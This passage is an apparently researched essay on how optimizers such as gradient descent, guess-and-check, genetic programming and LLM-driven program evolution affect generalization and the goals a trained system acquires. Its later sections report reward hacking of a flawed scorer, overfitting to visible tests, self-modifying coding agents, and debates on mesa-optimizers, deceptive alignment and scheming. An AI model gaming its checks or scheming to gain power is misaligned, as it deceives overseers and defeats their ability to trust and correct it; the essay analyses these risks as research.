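In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images. They recorded its answers on 100 test images and treated that list as the function it had learned. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible lists. They repeated the training a million times from different random starts and counted how often each list came up.

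Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 images would take far too long, so the researchers drew a million samples from a Gaussian process instead. This statistical model behaves exactly like a random network with infinitely wide layers.

The two methods largely agreed. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the simulated random draw. Functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random draws, and a few tens of functions made up 90% of each. By comparison, about one in 10²⁵ of all possible lists has three errors or fewer. The agreement extended to other networks and datasets, including film reviews, and to variants of SGD such as Adam. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the parameter-function map mainly explains good generalization and that the choice of optimizer has a second-order effect.

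The experiment has two weak points. The Gaussian process models infinitely wide networks, but real networks have finite width. The experiment also treats two networks as the same function if they agree on 100 test images, even if they would disagree on others.

### Guess and check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, avoided the approximation by making the task much smaller. Their "guess and check" method picks every weight at random, tests the network on the training images, and starts again if the network gets any of them wrong. It doesn't use gradients, and failed guesses don't affect later ones.

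Guess and check works only with very little data, because a classifier that guessed at random would get 32 two-way labels right about once in four billion tries. The researchers therefore tested LeNet, a small image network with more than 10,000 parameters, using between two and 32 training images from two classes. They showed that this network could fit its training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, so bad solutions existed. Guess and check nevertheless reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. To explain this, they proposed the volume hypothesis, that good solutions take up much more of the space of possible weights than bad ones.

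However, Chiang, Ni and colleagues compared networks only within groups that had a similar training loss after rescaling the weights. In the talk *Loss landscape is all you need*, they acknowledged that SGD would do much better without this grouping, because most networks found by guess and check have higher losses. The comparison shows that the two methods give similar results at the same loss, but it leaves out SGD's ability to reach a lower loss, which may be what SGD contributes.

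Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also found that Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from unusually large weights, spread evenly between −1 and 1. With weights this large, the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly, so the gradients nearly vanish and training stops too early. The size doesn't matter for guess and check, because scaling all the weights in a layer doesn't change which class the network predicts.

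Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks with each method on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With large starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, SGD rose to 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same. SGD also improved almost every network that guess and check had found, even though those networks already fitted all the training images. SGD therefore has a useful bias of its own in this setting.

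They also tested larger networks. Making the network wider improved the results of SGD but hardly changed those of guess and check, so they credit the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made guess and check worse, and made SGD worse or left it unchanged. They attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, and stress that it may be different with more data.

An experiment in *Neural Redshift* (2024) also shows that the architecture matters. Guess and check still gave good results with a different loss function, but not when a specially designed "unbiased learner" replaced the ordinary network. Random weights generalize well only if the representation makes simple functions common.

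### How the amount of data changes the answer

Mingard and colleagues found that SGD was close to a random choice when they used 10,000 training images, while Peleg and Hein found a large gap between the two with 16. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko suspected that the amount of data could explain such disagreements, and tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026).

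Guess and check is impractical at this size, because random answers would match 600 ten-way labels about once in 10⁶⁰⁰ tries. Pakman and colleagues instead used a method from physics, the Wang–Landau algorithm, to estimate how many networks exist at each combination of training and test accuracy. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time, and each visit to a combination increases a penalty that makes it less likely to enter that combination again. Common combinations need a larger penalty before the algorithm visits all combinations equally often, so the size of the penalty shows how common each one is.

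The researchers compared the test accuracy that gradient training achieved with the most common test accuracy among networks that fitted all the training images. Across three architectures and two datasets, gradient training's advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. A plausible reason is that each new example rules out more of the functions that fit by accident, which leaves fewer functions that the optimizer could end up with.

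Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved something similar for an idealized case. Suppose that a small network with w units in each of d layers can explain the data. Now choose at random from all larger networks, with W units in each of D layers, that fit n training examples. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the chosen network is wrong is at most about

w·d·W·D / n

up to logarithmic factors and constants. The larger network has about W²D weights, so one might expect to need at least that many examples. The proof gets by with fewer because the large network can contain a working copy of the small one. Only the weights leading into the copy, about wWD of them, have to take particular values, and the rest can vary freely. This freedom gives the good solutions an enormous volume.

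If W is 1,000, D is 10 and w is 10, the network has about ten million weights, of which only about 100,000 are constrained. But the guarantee is meaningful only with well over 100,000 examples. The guarantee helps explain why a random choice can generalize when data are plentiful, and it is consistent with the poor results of guess and check on 16 images.

Together, these studies suggest that the representation explains most of generalization when there is a lot of data, and that SGD contributes a substantial share when there is little. But they all start from networks that already fit the training data. Finding such a network is a separate problem, and for large networks, gradient descent is still the only way to find one from scratch with a practical amount of compute.

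### The same bias in biological evolution

A bias toward simplicity doesn't depend on gradients or neural networks. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, argue that it also appears in biology, where random mutations produce forms with simple descriptions much more often than complicated forms. Genes correspond to a neural network's parameters, and the organism's form corresponds to the function the network computes.

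Protein complexes, clusters of proteins that bind together, are one example. Many are highly symmetrical. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* explains that a symmetrical pattern of bonds takes less information to describe, so random mutation is more likely to produce it. Selection can only keep what mutation has produced. If a simple form and a complicated one would work equally well, the simple one will usually appear first and more often. The same paper found this bias in "biomorphs", the branching figures that Richard Dawkins's computer program draws from a short list of genes.

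The biological and neural network findings aren't fully independent, since the physicist Ard Louis co-wrote both Johnston and colleagues' paper and the two by Mingard's group, and all three use the same argument about random typing. Still, that argument applies at least as directly to GP, which starts from random programs, so GP's failure to scale is unlikely to come from a lack of simplicity bias. The obstacles in long programs, such as the rarity of working solutions and edits that have no effect, arise earlier, when the search is still looking for a program that fits.

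### How far small networks can settle the question

Almost all of this evidence about generalization comes from small networks that sort images into a few classes. Peleg and Hein's largest training set for guess and check had 32 images, and Mingard and colleagues' main network had about 1.9 million parameters. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* describes a test on a larger image network, VGG13, with 11 gradient methods and two methods without gradients. The networks trained by all 13 methods generalized far better than a linear model, although some did better than others. This supports the idea that good generalization doesn't require one particular optimizer, but it doesn't show that all 13 methods found the same function.

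Nobody can draw random weights until they happen to make a working language model, so the systems that matter most can't be tested directly. Language models learn from vast amounts of text, which might suggest that the optimizer makes little difference to them. But they are also far larger than the networks in the small experiments, and Peleg and Hein found that the advantage of SGD grew with width. Those experiments don't show which effect would be stronger in a language model.

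They also measure accuracy on new examples of the same kind as the training data. An optimizer could barely affect that accuracy and still change what a system does in unfamiliar situations, where two networks with equal test scores can behave quite differently.

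## What changed when language models began to propose the mutations?

Gradient descent had trouble assembling even a small logic circuit, but it can train a neural network that writes code. Since 2022, researchers have used such networks in evolutionary searches in place of random mutation and crossover. The candidates are still programs and are still scored, so the main difference from GP is where the edits come from.

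### Edits learned from human programmers

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used a "diff model", a language model trained on changes programmers had made to code on GitHub. The model learned to predict each change from the original file and the programmer's short description of the change. To mutate a program, the search gave the model the code and a general description, such as a request for a small change.

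One test compared the diff model with ordinary GP mutation on a function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. The function contained up to five bugs, and a single mutation had to fix them all. The first four were wrong variable names, and the fifth was a three in place of the two. GP's success rate fell exponentially as the number of bugs increased, and it never fixed all five in 100,000 attempts. The diff model could fix all five, and its success rate dropped only when the wrong number was added.

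We should expect this exponential fall from blind changes. If a random edit had a 1% chance of fixing any one bug, it would fix five at once about once in ten billion attempts. But human programmers tend to correct related mistakes together, and a model can learn this pattern from their changes. Random subtree swaps don't depend on what the code is for, and in a large tree they usually have no effect.

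Wrong variable names are a common human mistake, so this test favoured the diff model. But Lehman and colleagues also evolved hundreds of thousands of working programs from one mediocre program for a simulated walking robot, although the model had seen no such robots in training.

### How FunSearch works

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied the idea to open problems in mathematics. Their system, FunSearch, needs a program that scores solutions and a starting program, which can be trivial. The user usually also supplies a skeleton, a fixed program in which the search rewrites only one function. FunSearch then repeats these steps:

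1. Choose two programs from a database, favouring high scores and short code.
2. Show them to the language model, the worse one first, followed by the heading of a new version.
3. Let the model write the new version.
4. Run it, and discard it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer.
5. Score it and add it to the database.

The database keeps several populations separate so that they don't all converge on the same idea. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of them and restarts each with a good program from the better half. The model's weights never change, so all of the search's progress is stored in the database.

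One problem was to find large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points, no three of them on a line, in a grid with three positions along each dimension. FunSearch evolved a function to rank the points, and the skeleton added them in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any previously known, though only four of 140 runs succeeded.

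The search also had an inductive bias towards symmetry. On a related problem in 12 dimensions, three of five runs found a set of the maximum size, and all three sets were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of sets of that size are. Symmetric sets need less code to describe, and FunSearch favours short programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also credit the language model's tendency to write code like a person's, a tendency that classic GP lacks.

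### The same search without the language model

FunSearch differs from GP in more than how it edits programs, so the most informative test changes only the edits. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes a test that kept the rest of FunSearch but replaced the language model with random mutations that inserted, deleted or changed simple operations. The researchers even adjusted these mutations so that they could reach some of FunSearch's best programs.

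The task was to build as large a set of vectors as possible, up to a maximum of 3,003. Two of five runs with Codey, Google's code-writing model, reached the maximum within 2.5 million programs. No run with StarCoder, a freely available model, reached it, but the sets were still large enough to improve on an earlier mathematical record. Every run with random mutations levelled off at least 240 vectors short, even after more than 50 million programs.

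This is good evidence that blind variation is a bottleneck, because the scorer was the same and 20 times as many trials didn't make up the difference. But the evidence comes from only one problem, and the random version had no subtree crossover. Random mutation also did better than the researchers expected, which they attribute to the skeleton and the rest of the search procedure.

The comparison leaves out the model's training. According to the supplement's estimate, generating two million programs with StarCoder takes about 0.5% of the energy used to train it. Training the model by gradient descent, before the evolutionary search began, therefore took about 200 times as much energy as the search.

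### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), uses the same basic loop with stronger models and more information in each prompt.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programs the model writes | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many accelerator chips |
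| Effect of a larger model | No benefit | Better results |

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. It needs 48 multiplications, while Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they don't extend to larger matrices in the same way. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 matrix sizes in all.

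It evolved a program to search for these methods rather than writing them out directly, and it started from a standard program based on gradient descent. Gradient descent therefore both trained the language model and tuned the numbers inside the evolved program.

On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and beat it about 20%. It also made a calculation used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%.

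Another result recovered 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres that would otherwise have gone to waste. It came from a formula for choosing which machine should run a job:

score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

Here c and m are the fractions of the machine's free processing power and free memory that the job needs. Classic GP could easily represent a formula this small, so AlphaEvolve's value doesn't always come from writing longer programs.

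Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. On the multiplication problem, results were significantly worse when they used only a small language model, or when they gave the model the same starting program every time instead of letting it build on earlier ones. Starting from the same program every time also hurt results on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one.

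### How much does selection still contribute?

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested two much simpler searches and found that they can do nearly as well. One samples many independent programs from the model and keeps the best. The other also shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores.

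Two simple methods, independent sampling and a version that reused earlier programs, were compared with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. All used models from the same family and a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems taken from AlphaEvolve, and the version that reused earlier programs did so on six. Each simple method beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems.

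AlphaEvolve's published results were still better than both simple methods on five of the nine mathematical problems, though it probably had a much larger budget. In the 11-dimensional kissing problem, it placed 593 spheres, compared with 438 for the simple methods. Building on earlier programs evidently helps on some hard problems, but elaborate selection among them may matter much less.

The way people set up a problem can matter more than either. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote one problem to allow a wider class of solutions, all three methods improved its bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482. AlphaEvolve had improved it only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

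In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined the edits made in 121 runs of four systems. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. These results suggest that learned mutations can also waste many trials.

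### The successors of 2026

Newer systems give the language model more of the work. According to the University of Virginia's *Module* on coding agents, NVIDIA's AVO replaces the single edit with an agent that can test its change, read documentation and try again before submitting a program. *AgentDiscover* (2026) lets an agent run the whole search, while a separate program scores the results.

Some successors are simpler. The system in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) makes one model call per round and keeps no evolutionary database. The paper reports ten new records for fitting circles into a shape, at a total cost of $28.

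Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve also improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing data, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) describes teams of AI agents that worked on algorithms for chemistry and fusion research. According to Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026), the agents ran on Gemini 4 and verified their results with the proof checker Lean. These agents may not use an evolutionary loop, but like AlphaEvolve, they combine a model that proposes solutions with an automatic check.

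### What this says about the stall

Program search began to solve open research problems much more often once a gradient-trained language model proposed the edits. Better scorers and more computing power also helped, but random mutation still did worse in the FunSearch test, which kept the scorer fixed and gave random mutation many more trials. Random mutation was therefore probably a large part of why genetic programming stalled.

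That doesn't mean classic GP would have succeeded with a bigger budget. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the best program was typically six edits away from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on programming-contest tasks. Typical program length grew by a third on the mathematical tasks and hardly at all on the contest tasks. Most of the complexity came from the starting code and from what the model could write in one step. Koza had hoped selection would build complex programs from random ones, which these systems largely avoid having to do.

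### When the search exploits its scorer

Better edits also make a search better at finding mistakes in the scorer. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems on the task of writing a program to schedule 100 database transactions as quickly as possible. The scorer checked that the schedule was valid but not that it included every transaction. The highest-scoring program scheduled only one transaction and scored more than four times as high as any earlier result.

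Two of that system's 40 runs found this trick. At that rate, the chance that at least one run finds it is 5% with one run, about 40% with ten, and about 87% with 40. More searching therefore makes the winner more likely to be an exploit. A milder form of the problem is overfitting to the visible tests. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored contest programs on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems.

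The scheduling case is reward hacking by the search as a whole. The winning program only outputs a schedule and has no goal of skipping transactions. The language model may have written the shortcut by accident or because it recognized the gap in the scorer. Selection would have kept the shortcut either way, so we can't tell from the high score which explanation is right.

The question is harder when the evolved program is an agent. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved coding agents that rewrite their own code. Each agent consists of a language model with fixed weights and a program that controls the model's tools and working methods. The search picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the records of its test attempts, proposes an improvement and adds it to its code, which produces a new agent. The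 new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Over 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, rose from 20% to 50%. Versions without the archive or without self-modification did worse. The best agent scored 28.9% on a different coding test, compared with 14.2% for the original, so the gains weren't limited to SWE-bench. But Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, self-modification could amplify unwanted behaviour over many generations.

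Even if an agent learned to exploit its benchmark, that wouldn't show that evolution had given it a goal. Evolution changed only the code around the language model, and any goals in the model's weights would have come from its earlier training by gradient descent. The evolved code could still affect which of those goals the agent acts on, for example by changing its instructions or how it chooses between answers.

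## How could the choice of optimizer affect which goals a system acquires?

If the goals of an evolved coding agent come mostly from the language model inside it, we need to know whether gradient descent is more likely than other optimizers to produce unintended goals. No established theory answers this. The usual starting point is a 2019 paper in which Hubinger and colleagues asked when training would produce a mesa-optimizer (a system that itself searches for good actions) and what objective it would pursue.

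### When training favours a system that searches

A system can find good actions during training, while it runs, or both. A few fixed rules are enough to play perfect tic-tac-toe, so a system trained on the game doesn't need to search when it plays. In chess, the strongest programs of 2019 combined learned heuristics with an explicit search through possible moves.

Hubinger and colleagues measure this work in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and the system will face N kinds of situation that each need completely different behaviour. Training has to divide its bits among all N, but a search procedure works on whatever situation comes up. If it takes f(x) bits of training to build a procedure that supplies x bits, each situation gets

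(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 20 kinds of situation, the best choice is x = 10, which gives 505 bits per situation, barely more than the 500 without search. With 200 kinds, the best choice is x = 100, which gives 100 bits per situation, compared with 50 without search. Search therefore helps more in varied environments. The model exaggerates this advantage, because a rule learned in one situation often helps in another.

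An optimizer with a strong bias towards short descriptions could also favour search. A list of every turn in one long maze takes up a lot of space, while an algorithm that solves any maze can be short. Such an optimizer might therefore find the general maze solver even if training used only one maze.

Critics of this second argument reply that the shortest program is often very inefficient. One very short program for sorting a list shuffles it until it is in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items. A neural network does a fixed amount of calculation in each of a fixed number of layers, so any calculation it uses to compare candidate actions is unavailable for working out a good action directly. Gradient descent optimizes the weights within that limit and does little to favor short programs, so the critics expect it to produce networks that rely on many rules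 of thumb more often than networks that search explicitly.

This objection is weaker for tasks with few shortcuts, such as solving a new random maze. Search can also be less wasteful than shuffling, since general rules of thumb can narrow down the candidates and a large search can reuse the same machinery on its smaller parts. Hubinger and colleagues expected that memory would make search easier to learn, and current language models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the number of layers limits them less. A system can also steer towards a goal without comparing many candidates, as a thermostat does, so a lack of inner search would not rule out unintended goals.

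If the critics are right, GP tends towards inner search more than gradient descent does, at least when it rewards short programs and doesn't penalize long running times. GP would still have to find a program that does inner search.

### Why the objective may match only on the training data

Training scores what a system does, and its internal objective affects the score only through its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues express this in two lines:

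θ\* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of O_mesa(π | θ)

In the first line, the base optimizer picks the parameters θ whose behaviour does best on the training objective, O_base. In the second, the trained system picks the behaviour π that does best on its own objective, O_mesa. O_mesa doesn't appear in the first line, so internal objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training get the same score.

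In one of their examples, a lamp turns on ten seconds after every press of a button, and nothing else turns it on. A system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight both press the button as often as they can. The ten-second delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but training that scores only behaviour can't distinguish the two systems.

The wrong objective might also have an advantage. A proxy can save computation, because a system that directly pursues something useful doesn't have to work out each time why it is useful. Proxies may also develop earlier. To pursue the training objective, a system needs to model how its actions affect the proxy and how the proxy affects the objective. The second model is useless without the first, so training that improves a system in small steps will probably develop them in that order. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest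 that a system may become competent at pursuing proxies before it becomes better aligned, if it ever does.

None of this depends on gradients. Hubinger and colleagues classify both gradient descent and genetic algorithms as local search, which improves a system through a series of small changes. Any difference in the goals they produce has to come from more specific features of each optimizer.

### Which systems can the optimizer reach?

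A local search can find a capable system only if there is a path to it along which performance mostly improves. This could be a serious obstacle to finding a planner, which needs a model of the world, a way to generate plans and a way to score them. If each part is useless without the others, random edits have to produce all three at once. GP had the same difficulty when it had to fix several bugs with one mutation.

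In a network, all the parts of a planner can be present weakly. Suppose the benefit is a × b × c, where a, b and c are the strengths of three parts. If each strength is 0.1, the benefit is only 0.001, but its derivative with respect to each strength is 0.01. These derivatives are small but positive, so gradient descent can strengthen all three parts at once. It may therefore find planners that mutation would miss, along with the goals that come with them.

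Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the optimizer limits which functions a network can learn in practice, even if the architecture could represent many more. For instance, gradient descent usually settles on a solution close to its starting point, while a method that takes very large steps would not tend to.

The main objection is that a large network can change in so many directions that gradient descent can nearly always find a path to a solution it favours. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, reports this view but notes that biological evolution presumably has many directions available too. Evolution still seems to have trouble producing some designs, such as wheels, although wheels may also be of little use to most animals.

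### Which of several equally good systems does it favour?

Two optimizers can fit the same data perfectly and still give a system different priorities. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to go to doors in an environment where every door is red. To make this numerical, suppose the agent scores an object as w₁ × door-likeness + w₂ × redness. The only training example is a red door with door-likeness 2 and redness 1, and its score should be 5, so any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit.

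With both weights starting at zero, gradient descent changes them in proportion to the measurements and ends at w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1. A simplified version of the optimizer Adam uses only the sign of each derivative, changes every weight by the same amount, and ends with both weights at 5/3. Each agent then chooses between a blue door, measured as (2, 0), and a large red box, measured as (0, 3).

| Optimizer | Final weights | Score of blue door | Score of red box | Choice |
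|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2, 1 | 4 | 3 | Door |
| Sign of the derivative only | 1.67, 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 | Box |

Both agents had the same training data, the same starting weights and zero training error. With other measurements, the agent trained by gradient descent could just as well have chosen the box.

Researchers have proved that similar biases exist in simple models. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) summarizes results showing that when a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between them, while optimizers like Adam can select different solutions. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that on noisy financial data, the choice of optimizer can determine which function a network learns even when the test errors are statistically indistinguishable.

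Better data can remove the difference. If training also includes the red box with a correct score of zero, only w₁ = 2.5 and w₂ = 0 fit, and both optimizers reach those values. This agrees with the evidence that gradient descent's bias usually matters less as training data grow. But no dataset covers every situation an agent might meet, so some of what the agent learns may always depend on the optimizer.

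The kind of bias also matters. Hubinger and colleagues expect a preference for short descriptions to favour mesa-optimizers, and a preference for fast computation to disfavour them. But a preference for speed could favour proxies in any mesa-optimizers that appear, because proxies save computation.

Biological evolution selects DNA, which builds the brain only indirectly, so it has to compress the brain's design into a much smaller description. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel and suggest that it encourages inner search. Ordinary gradient descent has no such funnel because it sets every weight directly.

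### How finely does it assign blame?

A fitness score applies to the whole system, while a gradient gives each parameter its own correction. This difference can determine whether training is able to change a goal the system already has.

Suppose a network stores its objective in two identical modules and produces nonsense if their outputs disagree. Randomly mutating one module breaks the system, and the chance that two random mutations match is tiny. Selection will therefore preserve the objective, even if a different one would score better. The same design would not protect an objective from gradient descent.

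Let each module have one adjustable number, a and b, and let the score be

a + b − 1000(a − b)²

With a = b = 1, the score is 2. Raising only a by 0.1 lowers the score to −7.9, and so does raising only b. But the two derivatives are

∂/∂a = 1 − 2000(a − b)

∂/∂b = 1 + 2000(a − b)

When a and b are equal, both derivatives are 1, so gradient descent raises both numbers together. Raising each by 0.1 gives a score of 2.2. Each derivative measures the effect of changing one number while the other stays fixed, but the update uses both derivatives at once and so coordinates the two changes.

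This works only if the steps are small. If noise makes a and b slightly different, the derivatives pull them back together, but with a learning rate above 0.0005, each correction overshoots by more than the original error. The rule that checks whether a and b agree must also have usable derivatives, so its score can't jump suddenly from good to zero.

The advantage isn't unique to backpropagation either. ES estimates the same direction from scores if it uses enough perturbations. Mutation could also make the change if the modules were two uses of one piece of code, because a single edit would then alter both. The example therefore shows that some methods can make coordinated changes that others can't. It is little evidence about whether gradient descent produces safer goals, because coordinated changes can help build an unwanted objective as well as remove one.

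Gradient-based optimizers also differ in how they assign blame. Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. They compared SGD and AdamW, a version of Adam, with Shampoo, which also accounts for how changes to different weights interact. The network trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks, and its internal representation used fewer dimensions, even when training started from the same weights for all three optimizers. This is evidence that blame assignment affects what a network learns internally, although the experiment did not involve goals.

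### Does it keep a population?

Unlike a single model trained by gradient descent, a GP or GA population can contain several different goals at the same time.

Suppose 5 of 100 agents pursue the intended goal and 95 pursue a proxy, and both kinds score equally well. One kind will eventually take over by chance, and it will be the kind with the intended goal about 5% of the time. But if developers add a test on which agents with the intended goal score 20% better, and agents reproduce in proportion to their scores, the ratio of these agents to proxy agents grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. Agents with the intended goal should then be in the majority after about 17 generations, because they replace the proxy agents, even if no individual agent's goal changes.

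In practice, this advantage may not last. Populations tend to converge on descendants of a few successful candidates, so the intended goal could disappear before anyone adds the right test. In a large population, some candidate is also more likely to exploit a flaw in the scoring. Developers can get a similar advantage with gradient descent by training several networks and choosing among them. ES doesn't maintain competing goals, because it discards its perturbed copies after every step.

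### Does it favour systems that survive perturbation?

ES maximizes the average score of a group of nearby networks, so it can select a slightly worse network whose neighbours also score well. If one network scores 10 but typically drops to 2 when perturbed, and another scores 9 but drops only to 8, ES will favour the second. Gradient descent on the exact score could settle on either. GP has a similar tendency, because code that survives mutation and crossover leaves more working descendants.

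Noise in the weights during training could affect which goals a system acquires if some goals need more precise weights than others. An agent that behaves well only when it detects a test might depend on a long chain of calculations that noise could easily disrupt. But a crude proxy might also withstand noise better than the intended goal, and noise would then favour the proxy. Nobody knows which effect would be more common.

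SGD complicates the comparison because its random batches also add noise. Many researchers think the noise steers SGD towards "flat" solutions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Pascanu and colleagues cite SAM, an optimizer designed to seek flat solutions because they may generalize better.

Flatness is also hard to interpret. In the earlier network with two weights, the pairs (1, 2.5) and (0.1, 25) give the same function, because both products are 2.5. Adding 0.1 to the first weight raises the product by 0.25 in the first case and by 2.5 in the second. The second network is ten times as sensitive to this change, yet any goals we attribute to the two networks from their behaviour must be identical.

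### Can we count the possible goals?

Some researchers have tried to estimate the risk of unintended goals without a detailed theory of the optimizer, by comparing how many possible AIs of different kinds would score well in training. Carlsmith applies this to "scheming", in which an AI performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate such a plan, whether it involves paperclips, staples or happiness. An AI that isn't scheming needs a much more specific goal to do equally well. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the possible high-scoring AIs, and if training amounted to a random choice among them, it would probably produce a schemer.

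Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it, because gradient descent might favour one type over the other. Similarly, if Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, he may still eat Mexican food because he prefers it. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which there are so many ways to end up with a schemer that we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a reason to think training avoids it. Overall, Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that standard training methods would produce a schemer, given a goal-directed AI that is somewhat above human level and understands its own training.

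Evan Hubinger, the 2019 paper's lead author, is more pessimistic in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) and considers deception the default outcome. A deceptive model and one that really shares its developers' goals can behave identically throughout training, so the inductive bias of training determines which one results.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) respond with a parody of the counting argument. A network that works on new data has to learn a fairly specific function, while one that merely memorizes its training data can do anything on other inputs. There are vastly more functions of the second kind, so by the same reasoning networks should almost never generalize. Yet a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems did generalize. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't treat every possibility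 as equally likely just because we don't know which one training favours. They put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Defenders of counting reply that the parody counts functions when it should count parameter settings. Simple functions tend to correspond to more settings, so a count of settings can predict generalization. This supports the method, but not necessarily the conclusion about scheming, because nobody has shown that schemers occupy more of a real network's parameter space. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) takes a step towards such a count by estimating the chance that randomly chosen weights would give a network that behaves almost exactly like a particular trained one, but it doesn't sort networks by their goals.

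Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI will have a separate slot for its goal that training could fill with almost anything. They see a goal mainly as a convenient description of behaviour, and think we should predict it from the behaviour in the training data. That is a good reason not to imagine a list of interchangeable goals. But the agents in the door example still chose differently when the door was blue, even though they had no goal slot either.

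A classic probability puzzle shows why estimating a system's likely goals by counting the possible ones depends on the optimizer. If we draw a random line from edge to edge across a circle, the chance that it is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle depends on how we pick the line. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the chance as 1/3 if we pick the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. Similarly, the chance that a trained system acquires a particular goal depends on the optimizer, the starting weights and the data, so an estimate for gradient descent doesn't automatically apply to genetic programming.

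One commenter on that essay objected that intended goals would be a tiny fraction of possible goals under almost any reasonable way of picking them. The author replied with an analogy from biology. Among all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse, very few might produce legs, yet natural selection produces legs readily. Carlsmith agrees that strong selection can produce rare outcomes, just as engineers build working cars even though most arrangements of car parts don't work.

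Carlsmith also compares how pressures toward simplicity and speed would affect schemers. A schemer may be able to have a simpler goal, but in a model with a trillion parameters this might save at most a millionth of the capacity. A schemer also has to reason about why it should do well in training. If that takes ten of the 10,000 sequential calculation steps available, it uses 0.1% of them, a thousand times the fraction of capacity saved. These figures are rough illustrations, and capacity and time aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an optimizer with a stronger preference for speed would be less likely to produce schemers.

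### Does the path of training matter?

People who make counting arguments usually assume that only the finished systems matter, not the order in which training builds their parts. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. If path dependence is high, a small change early in training can alter how the final model behaves in new situations.

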